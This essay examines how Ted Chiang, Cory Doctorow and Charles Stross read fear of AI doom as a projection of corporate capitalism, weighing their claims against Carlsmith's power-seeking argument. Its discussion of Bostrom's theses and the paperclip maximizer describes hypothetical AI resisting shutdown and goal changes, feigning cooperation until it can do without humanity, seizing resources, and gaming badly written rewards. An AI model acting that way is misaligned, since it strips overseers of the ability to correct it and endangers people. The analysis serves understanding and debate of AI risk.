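# Ted Chiang, Cory Doctorow and the Reading of AI Doom as a Projection of Silicon Valley Capitalism

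## The fear of a runaway machine, and the writers who questioned it

AI doom is an informal name for the view that advanced artificial intelligence may kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Outsiders often call people who hold this view doomers, a label many of them reject. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who ran a research institute at Oxford, gave the idea much of its present shape in the 2000s and early 2010s. Elon Musk brought it to a mass audience in 2017, and by 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose research made current AI possible, were also voicing serious concern.

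Some of the best-known critics of the argument for AI doom write science fiction. Ted Chiang, whose novella became the film *Arrival*, argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) that technologists who imagine a machine wrecking the world in pursuit of a goal are picturing their own companies. That same month, the British novelist Charles Stross described corporations as "very old, very slow AIs" in a talk he published as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, agreed with both and has since called talk of doom a distraction or a sales pitch. Readers can learn a good deal from all three about the people who fear AI and the economy those people work in. Whether this answers the argument for AI doom is much harder to settle and depends on what the argument is.

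### The argument, premise by premise

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the argument its most careful standard form. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set a date of 2070 and laid out six premises, each of which supposes that the earlier ones hold:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power (research, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans.
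2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will in fact seek power in unintended ways, and will do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
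6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Since each premise is conditional on the ones before it, the probability of the whole argument is the product of the six probabilities. A reader who gave every premise a 60 per cent chance would get a total of just under 5 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5 per cent in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it above 10 per cent. People who agree about most of the premises can still reach very different estimates, and a critic who wants to lower the estimate has to say which premise is weaker than it looks.

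The premises about feasibility and incentives are forecasts about engineering and commerce. The later premises depend on a reason to expect a machine to cause trouble even though nobody designed it to, and most authors draw that reason from two theses that Bostrom (2012) defended in *The Superintelligent Will*.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which does not include wisdom. He argues that a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty would let it see that its goal was foolish. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about anything that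 will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom therefore concludes that the thesis can be true even if there are objective moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being.

Orthogonality is a thesis about which minds are possible, and by itself it gives no reason to think that a real AI system would have bad goals. That reason comes from the difficulty of alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects small failures of alignment from the research literature. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, and because the reward was badly written, the agent learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in surroundings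 full of keys it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Its training had gone well enough, but the goal it learned differed from the intended one in a new setting. Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the argument for AI doom, grants that failures like these will occur to some degree but disputes that they will become as large as the argument requires.

The other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, and so are likely to pursue them. Bostrom names five such means. An agent has reason to stay in existence, because it can do nothing for its goal once it is switched off, and to keep its present goal, because otherwise it will work for something else. It also has reason to become more intelligent, to improve its technology and to acquire resources, since matter and energy are useful for nearly any project. A machine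 would have these reasons without greed or a survival instinct, and would have grounds to resist shutdown even if it placed no value on its own life. Carlsmith contrasts this with an ordinary industrial accident. Contamination from a nuclear plant is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it, as a power-seeking system would.

Bostrom attaches conditions to the thesis. An agent may gain little from expansion if it has no easy way to gather resources or faces rivals of similar strength, and the reasoning is strongest for a machine with no serious competitor. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent reach its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue power, which the usual wording blurs together. Money would help most people get what they want, yet few rob banks, because they also care about other things. The argument for AI doom requires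 the still stronger claim that many agents would seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

### The paperclip maximizer

Bostrom's best-known illustration, the paperclip machine, is older than both theses. It appears in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The paper explicitly excludes corporations because they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects. It first uses the paperclip machine to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. The machine's only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers create such a machine by mistake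 when designing its goal, and it begins turning the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

The two theses explain why the story ends badly for people. Orthogonality means that the machine's intelligence does nothing to improve its goal. Instrumental convergence gives it reason to remove anyone who might switch it off or reprogram it, and to use any matter within reach, including human bodies and farmland. It could cause a catastrophe without ill will, because its goal gives no weight to human welfare. Good behaviour early on would be little comfort, because the machine would cooperate for as long as cooperation produced more paperclips. Bostrom warns that its conduct could change at once when it expected to do better without humanity.

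A more modest goal would not necessarily stop a machine from using ever more resources. Bostrom discussed that remedy in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarizes the objection. An agent whose goal is to make exactly ten paperclips, and which seems to have made them, can always check again to become a little more certain that there are ten. Checking takes resources, and the goal sets no point at which to stop. Bostrom calls this failure "infrastructure profusion".

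Bostrom's paperclips are a placeholder, and he offers two equally good examples that have nothing to do with making or selling goods: counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi. Popular versions tend to give the machine a commercial task. Mark O'Connell, an Irish writer who spent months among believers in AI risk for his book *To Be a Machine*, has the AI working for a stationery company when he retells the story in The Irish Times. In Musk's version, which is the one Chiang set out to interpret, the machine picks strawberries.

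Carlsmith does not assume that AI will improve in a sudden leap or that one machine will come to dominate the world, and he avoids relying on the model of a machine that maximizes a single quantity. An objection to the paperclip maximizer as a story may therefore not affect his six premises.

### How the dispute reached the public

- April 2017: *Vanity Fair* publishes Musk's example of an AI that sets out to pick strawberries and ends by covering the Earth with strawberry fields.
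- Summer 2017: Musk tells the National Governors Association in the United States that AI is "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization".
- December 2017: BuzzFeed News publishes Chiang's essay on the 18th. Stross gives his talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig, and Doctorow recommends it on the website Boing Boing on the 29th.
- 2023: In the months after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, leading AI researchers sign public statements calling for more attention to existential risk, and the argument over their motives starts up again.
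- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigns with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He puts the chance at about 10 per cent, and newspapers around the world take up the question.

### Five claims that travel together

The critique of AI doom combines five claims that are often treated as one. Each needs different evidence, and a writer can accept some while rejecting others.

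One claim is that corporations already behave like the runaway machine in the story. Stross makes it in the vocabulary of AI risk. Whatever a company sells, he argues, it must bring in revenue to survive, so companies with quite different purposes converge on the same instrumental goal. This claim is about corporations, and it leaves open what future machines will do and why anyone fears them.

Projection means attributing one's own unacknowledged traits to someone or something else. Calling the fear of a runaway machine a projection is a claim about the people who hold it. It offers an explanation of where their fear came from and assumes that they are sincere. Chiang writes that Silicon Valley's capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He never uses the psychological term, as the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely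 Smart Computers* (2018), but others used it immediately. The headline of Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang* (2017), published the same day as Chiang's essay, called Musk's fear "a projection of his repressed terror of runaway corporations".

The charge of hype is also aimed at the people who warn of AI doom, and in its bluntest form, the charge is that they are insincere. The reasoning is that a product that could wipe out humanity must be very powerful, and investors pay for power. O'Connell argues along these lines in The Irish Times, writing that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and serve the industry's hunger for capital. This is milder than an accusation of lying, because a sincere belief can also be good for business. Some critics go further and allege that the companies spread the fear on purpose, but proving that would require evidence of their motives.

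Another objection is that fear of a future catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI companies are doing now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), in which a group of philosophers reconstruct three common objections, calls this the "Distraction Argument". For Chiang in 2017, the neglected harm was the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon. The objection involves both sides of the division between people and machines. Part of it is a claim about the public that could be checked, that talk of extinction crowds out other worries. The rest depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and judging that requires some view about the machines.

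Only the last claim, that the machines will not be as the doomers fear, is directly about the machines. In 2017 Stross saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming any time soon, which counts against the first of Carlsmith's premises. Chiang called superintelligence poorly defined. He also proposed that the best test of human-level thinking in a machine would be insight, meaning the ability to step back, notice one's own pattern of behaviour and ask whether the goal is a good one. This proposal is relevant to orthogonality, and through it to the premises about unintended power-seeking. By 2021 he was writing directly about machine self-improvement in a *New Yorker* essay. Locus' *Blinks* (2021) lists the essay's subtitle, which predicts that the singularity, the supposed moment of runaway progress in AI, "will probably never come".

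The claims are easy to combine. In a single sentence of his December 2017 post on Boing Boing, Doctorow says both that corporations are "slow AIs" and that captains of industry are projecting their fears of their own businesses onto computers. Chiang makes four of the five claims in his essay. He considers the other, that the warnings are a ploy by the technology companies, but rejects it and concludes that the fears are "probably genuine". He and the later Doctorow disagree on that point.

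## Ted Chiang's argument, from 2017 to 2026

Near the end of his 2017 essay, Chiang says he thinks the doomsayers are sincere. His argument depends on this, because he wants to explain why technologists believe in a runaway machine, and there would be little to explain if they were only pretending. In later essays and interviews he turned to other people's fears and to other kinds of talk about AI. All these pieces concern different people and need different evidence, though it is easy to quote them as one argument.

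### The essay of December 2017

BuzzFeed News asked a group of writers to consider the forces that had shaped their lives in 2017, and Chiang wrote about capitalism, Silicon Valley and its fear of superintelligent AI. The essay is now titled "Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear". When Scott Alexander replied to it in January 2018, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, he gave the title as "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism", which the blogger Paul Robert Lloyd identifies as the original. The older title suggests an argument that AI is not dangerous. The newer one fits the text better, since Chiang spends most of it on how the industry resembles the thing it fears. He may have chosen neither title. He told Crockett (2025), in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, that he had not picked the title of a later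 essay, on AI and art.

Chiang starts with Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI and never mentions paperclips. In the example, the AI redesigns itself to get better at its job and causes human extinction as a side effect. Chiang writes that most people find this absurd, yet a surprising number of technologists think it illustrates a real danger, and he asks why they do. Because his question is about the technologists, he assumes the scenario is absurd and has not yet given a reader who finds it plausible any reason to reconsider.

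Chiang answers that technologists know entities like this from work. The strawberry machine grows exponentially and destroys its competitors until it has a monopoly, which is what every tech startup would like to do. He supports this by noting that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems too abstract for people to understand. If the idea doesn't itself imply a conqueror, something about the people who imagine one must explain the choice.

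Bostrom would contest this step. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals would tend to seek resources, so even Chiang's harmless mathematician would have reason to acquire more computers. This is a reason to expect a conquering superintelligence that doesn't depend on where the person predicting it works. Chiang's essay does not discuss the thesis. If the thesis holds, technologists could have reached their picture of superintelligence by reasoning, and startup culture would at most have made it easier to accept.

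Chiang then turns to insight, a term he takes from psychology, where a person with a mental illness has insight if they know that they are ill. He used to find it odd that the machines in doomsday stories could solve problems no human could, yet never asked, as nearly every adult has, whether their plan was a good idea. He says this stopped puzzling him when he saw that corporations are also machines without insight, and that we already live among them. He mainly uses the oddity to make this comparison, but in his last paragraph he comes close to objecting that so clever a machine would stop and think. There he writes that a superintelligent AI "ought to realize" that a planet of strawberry fields is in nobody's interest.

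Chiang grants that the people who run corporations have insight, but he argues that capitalism does not reward them for using it and even erodes it, because it requires them to replace their own judgement of what is good with "whatever the market decides". This could be true without any executive being stupid or wicked. But it is a broad claim about how markets affect people's judgement, and Chiang illustrates it with the conduct of a few technology companies, without offering evidence about how executives reach their decisions.

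If corporations cannot restrain themselves, governments have to, and Chiang argues that governments have hardly tried on the internet. In 1996 John Perry Barlow published a manifesto denying that governments had any jurisdiction over cyberspace, and people in technology have treated that as an axiom ever since. Chiang finds the same assumption in forecasts about AI. When someone suggests that humans would never give a machine so much autonomy, he writes, forecasters reply that the idea of an off switch does not even apply. They assume the question is who is going to stop the machine, not who is going to let it act. Chiang recognizes this as the motto of Silicon Valley libertarians who admire the novelist Ayn Rand.

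His examples of startup culture are Facebook and Uber. Facebook changed its motto from "Move fast and break things" to "Move fast with stable infrastructure", but it meant its own infrastructure. Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. The company presented this as disruption of the car-loan industry, but Chiang writes that everyone else recognized it as predatory lending. He jokes that an AI seeking investment could describe its strawberry fields as a long overdue disruption of global land use policy.

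Some observers had proposed making superintelligent AI "friendly", with goals that match human goals. Chiang finds this ironic in a society that did nothing to match the goals of Facebook and Amazon to the public good. He thinks the proposal appeals to people because designing a friendly AI is more fun to think about than regulating an industry, just as a zombie apocalypse is more fun to plan for than global warming. This is a mild version of the complaint that AI doom distracts people from present harm, since it blames a preference for entertaining problems rather than a plot to divert attention.

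Chiang briefly discussed AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind division that had become the world's best Go player within days by playing only against itself. He was impressed but not worried, because its methods were no use for physical tasks, and a robot that could walk into a kitchen and scramble some eggs was still a long way off. The power of Google, Facebook and Amazon concerned him far more. He thought it was almost impossible to run a business online without Google's services. He considered the three companies' dominance deeply anticompetitive, but regulators left them alone because they did not show the traditional sign of a monopoly, raising prices for consumers.

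### Why Chiang rejected the red-herring theory

Before his line about a devil in Silicon Valley's own image, Chiang considers the theory that companies like Google and Facebook spread fear of superintelligent AI on purpose, to distract the public from their trade in users' data. He finds the theory tempting and thinks such companies would have a real motive, since warnings about a future danger would be an effective distraction. Most smartphone apps have a paid version without advertisements, and he argues that Facebook could offer one that also collected no data. He concludes that it does not want to, because its goal is to show people advertisements.

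Chiang then rejects the theory because it does not fit what people had said. If it were right, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, should have been giving the loudest warnings. But Zuckerberg was "pretty complacent about AI", and the warnings were coming from people such as Musk. Anyone who cites the essay to support the view that AI doom is a marketing trick misreads it on this point.

Chiang sensibly asks who would gain from a claim and then looks at whether they made it, but his test is narrow. He names Google as a suspect but checks only Zuckerberg, and he considers only one motive. A company might welcome fear of AI for other reasons, such as making its product look powerful, and Zuckerberg's calm is poor evidence about companies with a different business.

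Chiang adds that a sincere fear need not reflect a real threat. He thinks it reflects "the inability of technologists to conceive of moderation as a virtue". In his account, Bill Gates and Elon Musk assume that a superintelligent AI would stop at nothing because they took that attitude themselves, and they worry only now that something else might be better at it than they were. This is a claim about cause, but Chiang has shown, at most, that the imagined machine resembles the billionaires' companies. He gives no evidence of how Gates or Musk came to their views. They could have come to them by reading or argument, and at least one person with similar views, Bostrom, was an academic philosopher.

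After alluding to a saying about the end of the world and the end of capitalism, Chiang finishes with a modest request. He says that people who get carried away by a goal often need a friend or a therapist to point it out, and that companies need a similar wake-up call to see that a larger market share does not justify ignoring everything else. He explicitly does not ask them to abandon capitalism, only to rethink how they practise it. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017), which appeared two days later, made the essay sound more alarming by presenting its question as whether predatory capitalism will destroy life on Earth, which Chiang does not ask. However, his request fits poorly with his own diagnosis. If markets reduce the insight of the people in charge, a plea for insight is unlikely to move them, and regulation, whose absence he complains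 of earlier, would seem the more natural remedy.

### Fears about capitalism: the 2021 interview

Chiang restated the argument in 2021, in an interview with Ezra Klein for a New York Times podcast. Klein said that many technologists and philosophers expect superintelligent AI and worry that it will kill everyone, and he asked what that worry reflects. Chiang answered that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and that the same is true of most fears of technology. He said that people fear how capitalism will use technology against them.

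Chiang's 2017 argument explained the fear of billionaires who saw their own ruthlessness in a machine, while his 2021 argument explained the fear of ordinary people who expect companies to use a new technology at their expense. Only the 2017 argument is about projection, because the ordinary people's expectation is neither unconscious nor mistaken. A worker who fears that her employer will replace her with software has identified a real danger and at most blames the wrong party.

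To support the claim, Chiang asked Klein to imagine that the whole world ran on the principles of Denmark or another Scandinavian country, with universal health care, child care for everyone, perhaps free college and some form of basic income. He thought people there would worry much less about a new technology than they do now. He argued that companies lay people off because they want to reduce their costs, not because technology inherently puts people out of work. In a caveat that quotations tend to leave out, he added that not all technology would be benign in such a world. But people could judge its merits and drawbacks without having to ask how a corporation would use it against them.

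The thought experiment works well for unemployment. With a strong safety net, losing a job to a machine harms a person much less, so people should fear it less. It does not work for the worry Klein asked about. A safety net would not make a misaligned machine easier to switch off, and a Danish laboratory could give a machine a bad goal as easily as a Californian one. A world with less commercial pressure might build such machines more slowly and test them longer, which would weaken Carlsmith's premise about incentives. But Chiang's answer to Klein was about jobs, costs and profits. On his own terms, extinction is one of the drawbacks of "technology as a technology" that a Danish world would still have to assess.

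His other reasons for setting extinction aside were about machines. He told Klein that software was then simpler than an amoeba. It would have to reach the level of an ant, a mouse, a dog and a chimpanzee before it reached ours, and he did not expect a sudden leap past humans. He thought people would be making machines suffer, as they already do with animals, long before any machine could threaten people. He accepted that a thinking machine was possible, since human beings are themselves complex machines and no physical law forbids building another kind that is a moral agent. His doubts were about the path and the timing. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, an account from the University of Notre Dame, where Chiang was an artist in residence, reports that he argued some of AI's alleged dangers are unwarranted. His line about capitalism does not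 support that conclusion, which rests on his claims about machines.

Even so, this is the line that others have repeated most. Klein returned to it in a 2023 column, which Portside republished as *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?*, and wrote that it kept coming to mind. The security expert Bruce Schneier gave a stronger version in a passage that the networking blog ipSpace reproduced in *Worth Reading* (2023). According to Schneier, Chiang has said that people who fear extinction by AI are really afraid of "uncontrolled capitalism", and that the paperclip maximizer is a caricature of every startup's business plan. Schneier's paraphrase combines the 2017 essay with the 2021 interview and changes both. The essay's example used strawberries, not paperclips. In the interview, Chiang said "most fears", which allows that some fears of AI, possibly including fear of extinction, have nothing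 to do with capitalism.

### McKinsey and ExxonMobil

By 2023 ChatGPT had made AI an ordinary product, and TIME was calling Chiang one of the sharpest critics of the technology and the corporations behind it. That year The New Yorker published his essay *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, named after the management consultancy. Unlike the 2017 essay, it refers to paperclips. Chiang writes that the doomsday scenario is "A.I.-supercharged corporations destroying the environment and the working class" for the sake of shareholder value, not an AI that turns the planet into paperclips.

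*Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes Chiang on two meanings of "AI" and the question each raises. If AI is a set of technologies that vendors sell to companies to help them cut costs, the question is how to keep those technologies from acting as "capital's willing executioners". If AI is a semi-autonomous program that solves the problems people give it, the question is how to stop it from helping corporations make people's lives worse. In both cases, the software follows a company's orders.

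In 2017, Chiang therefore read the superintelligent machine as a fictional portrait of the corporation, whereas in 2023 he treats AI as a real tool that corporations use. He no longer needs to explain anyone's psychology, because the harm he describes could happen whatever technologists fear or believe. But his sentence about doomsday replaces one scenario with another without giving a reason to think the first is false. Companies could use obedient AI to crush their workers in one decade and lose control of a more capable system in the next.

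Pennington (2023), a blogger who covers the media business, found the comparison with McKinsey both encouraging and alarming. If AI is like a consultancy, people can decide what to hire it for and so shape its effect on society. But the people best placed to decide are executives such as Zuckerberg and Musk, who would have to put something ahead of profit. Chiang's 2017 essay had left the same difficulty unresolved.

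In January 2025 Chiang told Crockett that he dislikes the phrase "the alignment problem", because he doubts that it refers to anything different from the old problems of how to be a good person and how to build a good society. He asked whether we should call it an alignment problem when corporations behave badly. He said that large corporations behave much worse than most of their employees, and he did not believe that solving a mathematical problem could fix this.

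He then asked Crockett to imagine two machines. One is better than humans at accomplishing tasks and does exactly what its user says. Chiang said he would not want ExxonMobil to have it. The other does what is best for the whole world, even when people ask it for something else. He said no corporation would buy that one, and that if corporations wanted one they would already be behaving differently. Crockett suggested that people might teach values to an AI as they do to children. Chiang replied that ExxonMobil's executives were almost certainly taught as children to treat others as they would like to be treated.

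This is a good argument against anyone who thinks all would be well if machines did what their makers intended, but it doesn't show that they will. Chiang assumes that somebody has already solved the technical problem of making a machine obey, whereas Carlsmith's premises concern machines that escape their owners' control, which ExxonMobil presumably would not want either. Someone could accept Chiang's whole dilemma and conclude that there are two problems, getting machines to obey and deciding whom they should obey.

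Later in the same interview, Chiang told Crockett that AI systems lack preferences, and that this will be true of any system we build in the foreseeable future. In his analogy, a woodworker may keep a chisel sharp for years, but the chisel does not want to be sharp. If he is right, it is hard to see why an AI system would seek power on its own account, which would count against Carlsmith. Chiang states the lack of preferences as a fact about the technology and supports it mainly by analogy.

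In June 2025, Chiang told Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, that Musk and Zuckerberg had clearly read a lot of science fiction and had learned the opposite of what its writers intended. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, is a fan of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels and seems not to have noticed that they are socialist. Chiang suspects that such readers go wrong because they treat fiction as a blueprint. As in his 2017 essay, he attributes what technologists see in a story to the technologists themselves, and his evidence is still his own interpretation, from outside, of a few famous men.

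### The smokescreen of 2026

In 2026 Chiang's main target was the suggestion that AI systems have minds. He opens *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* (2026), an essay for The Atlantic, with a jibe that Anthropic may excel most of all at anthropomorphism. He quotes from the 84-page "constitution" that the company wrote for its model Claude, including a statement that Claude's moral status is "deeply uncertain". *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* (Toohey, 2026) summarizes his central argument. A language model asked to continue a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan will produce dialogue, but nobody supposes that it has brought two conscious men into being. Chiang argues that nothing fundamental changes when the characters are a helpful chatbot and a user, and a real person types the user's lines, so that person is talking to a character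 as fictional as Caesar.

That July he took the point further at Celsius 232, a festival of fantastic fiction in Spain. In Gamereactor's *Science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has already dismissed the romanticised idea of AI*, he says the question in science fiction used to be whether you should let a machine make your decisions. He finds that question philosophically interesting, because a machine might decide better than people do. But he says the question now is "Should you let Amazon make your decisions?", and he sees no good argument for saying yes. He regards generative AI as a tool of corporate power, not a thinking machine. He says companies have an interest in suggesting that it might think better than you do, and that whenever they do so it is "nothing more than a smokescreen" for increasing their power over people.

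Chiang's 2026 smokescreen claim is close to the red-herring theory he rejected in 2017, but the claim and the earlier rejection are compatible because they are about different kinds of talk. In 2017 he was judging warnings from individual doomsayers such as Musk that a superintelligent machine would destroy civilization. In 2026 he is judging companies' suggestion that their products think, perhaps better than their customers. The warnings should make people wary of AI, while companies that praise their products' judgement want people to rely on it. In the Gamereactor remarks, Chiang does not mention doom or take back what he said about the doomsayers' sincerity.

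However, he has become quicker to assign motives. In 2017 he saw that a distraction would serve Facebook's interests, then checked whether the company's head was creating one. In 2026 he concludes that talk of thinking machines is a smokescreen because it serves the companies' interests, without making a similar check. Those interests are a reason to suspect a motive, but people often sincerely believe what suits them, as his own 2017 account of the technologists implies.

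The two kinds of talk can also overlap. A company that warns that its next model could outwit humanity is suggesting that the model can think, and Chiang's words to Gamereactor would apply to that suggestion. Someone who accepts his 2026 view therefore has some reason to distrust warnings of doom from AI companies, but much less reason to distrust the same warnings from a university researcher with nothing to sell.

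Chiang returned to the subject in October 2026, in an interview with the novelist Charlie Jane Anders (2026), *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*. He had recently quoted the writer Ali Alkhatib, who calls AI "an ideological project" to move authority from individuals to centralized power, and he told Anders he found this view useful. He said AI's promoters call it a mere tool, like a hammer, while insisting that it will transform the world in a way no hammer could. Returning to his McKinsey essay, he said it is very easy to see how AI helps capital against labour and very hard to see how it does the reverse.

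Alkhatib's definition takes the argument about as far from machines as it can go, because if "AI" names a political project, then statements about AI are statements about the people who run it. But a definition cannot settle what a piece of software will do once someone has built it, so the question behind AI doom remains open whatever the software is called.

### Which steps concern machines

Only a claim about machines, or about what people will do with them, can change an estimate like Carlsmith's. In these pieces, Chiang makes fewer and briefer claims about machines than about people, and he argues for them less fully. Some of his claims about people would raise the estimate if true, because a company that ignores consequences and escapes regulation is more likely than a cautious company to release a dangerous system. The table sorts the main steps of his argument by subject and shows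 which part of Carlsmith's argument, if any, each one bears on.

| Chiang's step | Year | Concerns | Part of Carlsmith's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is so vague an idea that no one form of it is likelier than another | 2017 | Machines | Unintended power-seeking |
| A machine that thinks at a human level would show insight | 2017 | Machines | Unintended power-seeking |
| The methods behind AlphaGo Zero are no use for physical tasks | 2017 | Machines | Feasibility |
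| Software will improve step by step, without a leap past humans | 2021 | Machines | Feasibility |
| AI systems have no preferences and will have none in the foreseeable future | 2025 | Machines | Unintended power-seeking |
| Generative AI is not a thinking machine | 2026 | Machines | Feasibility |
| Startups seek growth and monopoly whatever the consequences | 2017 | People | Incentives to deploy |
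| Markets do not reward executives for insight | 2017 | People | Incentives to deploy |
| Technology companies escape outside control | 2017 | People | Incentives to deploy |
| Friendly AI is more fun to think about than regulation | 2017 | People | None |
| The doomsayers' fears are probably genuine | 2017 | People | None |
| Technologists imagine a ruthless machine because they are ruthless | 2017 | People | None |
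| Most fears about AI are fears about capitalism | 2021 | People | None |
| Corporations will use AI against workers and the environment | 2023 | People | None |
| No corporation would buy an AI that put the world's good above its orders | 2025 | People | Incentives to deploy |
| Companies' talk of thinking machines is a smokescreen | 2026 | People | None |

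## Is a corporation like a runaway AI?

Chiang compared companies to a runaway machine to explain why technologists fear one. But the comparison is also a claim about how companies and machines behave, and that claim could be right even if he misjudged the technologists. Other writers had been making the same comparison since the 1950s, some to warn about companies and machines and some to forecast what machines would do.

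### Machines of flesh and blood

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, warned his readers against handing decisions to machines, because even a machine that learns may not decide as they would. He applied the same warning to armies, government bureaus, large laboratories and corporations. When an organization uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, it matters little that its raw material is flesh and blood. He compared such organizations to the Monkey's Paw, a talisman in a story by W. W. Jacobs that grants wishes to the letter. A father who wishes for £200 receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener feared both machines and organizations because they may give people what they asked for rather than what they wanted. He did not think that people who feared machines were really afraid of something else.

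People who worried about AI also noticed the likeness. *The UFAI among us*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", considers how much corporations' values differ from those of humans. Most corporations do not get bored, for example, and they rarely give one another money without expecting a gain. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (2013) responds to a story about an AI that wants people to press a button and works out that it would get more presses by killing everyone and automating the job. The blogger Eugene Wei, in *The singularity already happened*, quotes the reply that we already have a machine like that. Firms that maximize profit have added a lot of value to the world, but they harm people in many important cases and are very good at making sure their own needs are met. Later versions of the comparison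 tend to leave out the value that firms have added.

In *Skynet Ascendant*, a magazine column named after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, Doctorow (2015) argued that corporations run on a kind of code made up of financial regulation and accounting practices. He wrote that this code obliges managers to make workers or customers miserable whenever doing so would make an investor richer, unless the misery would hurt the quarterly return. He compared people to the bacteria in a corporation's gut. The corporation needs them to survive but can replace any of them, and it attacks the troublesome ones without emotion. Doctorow overstated the legal obligation. American courts generally defer to directors' judgement about what serves a company, so a board can raise wages on the ground that loyal staff are good for business. Pressure from competitors and shareholders may push managers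 in the direction he described, but the law seldom requires them to treat people cruelly.

Doctorow's language had grown stronger by April 2026. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, on his blog Pluralistic, he calls limited liability corporations "artificial lifeforms" that people built and lost control of, and says they have conquered legislatures, agencies and courts. A day earlier, in *Rights for robots*, he had argued that legal personhood for corporations has been a disaster and that chatbots should not get it either. He also called it madness to ascribe personalities to corporations and sort them into moral and immoral ones. That is hard to reconcile with the next day's post, which describes corporations as remorseless and malevolent. His 2015 image of gut bacteria is a better comparison with Bostrom's paperclip machine, which bears people no ill will.

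David Runciman, a political scientist at Cambridge, extended the comparison to governments. *The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) describes how people gave control of their lives to states and corporations before they began giving it to AI. His literary agency, InkWell Management, dates the first handover to about 300 years ago. Publishers Weekly, summarizing the book, describes states and corporations as "artificial persons" that can pursue purposes that outlive any human being. Kirkus Reviews quotes Runciman as saying that they are "both like and unlike AIs".

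Runciman draws a more hopeful lesson than Doctorow. According to Blake Smith, who reviewed the book for *Literary Review*, he thinks states and corporations offer a model for understanding AI and will also be the best means of restraining it. *Digital Democracies Lecture Series hosts David Runciman*, a notice from the Technical University of Munich, describes the practical task as making the checks that societies have placed on governments and companies relevant to AI. This assumes that states, corporations or both are under control. In *David Runciman's armchair politics*, a hostile review in the *New Statesman*, Eagleton (2023) objects that the book never questions the supremacy of the state. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* points out that governments make their own laws, which is a reason for unease even for readers who don't share Eagleton's politics.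 It concludes that a superintelligent machine would be much more hazardous in a government's hands than in a company's.

### Stross's forecast from the history of companies

Stross made the most ambitious use of the comparison. In his December 2017 keynote, he asked what the history of companies can tell us about the AI now arriving. He joked that artificial intelligence appeared no earlier than 1553 and no later than 1844, when an act of Parliament let anyone register a company for a fee. He then read out an eighteenth-century definition of a corporation as many individuals united into one body, with "perpetual succession" and able to act in several respects as an individual, and asked whether it sounded like software. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a note from an American economics think tank, highlighted this part of the talk and called the business corporation "our template" for thinking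 about non-human minds.

Most of the resemblances Stross listed concern how a company relates to the people who make it up. A company keeps an employee only while that person does the job more efficiently than software would, and it can replace any employee with another. Even chief executives are dispensable if they damage the company. Musk feared a paperclip maximizer, but Stross thought several of Musk's own companies fitted that description. He saw Tesla as maximizing batteries and SpaceX as maximizing payloads in orbit.

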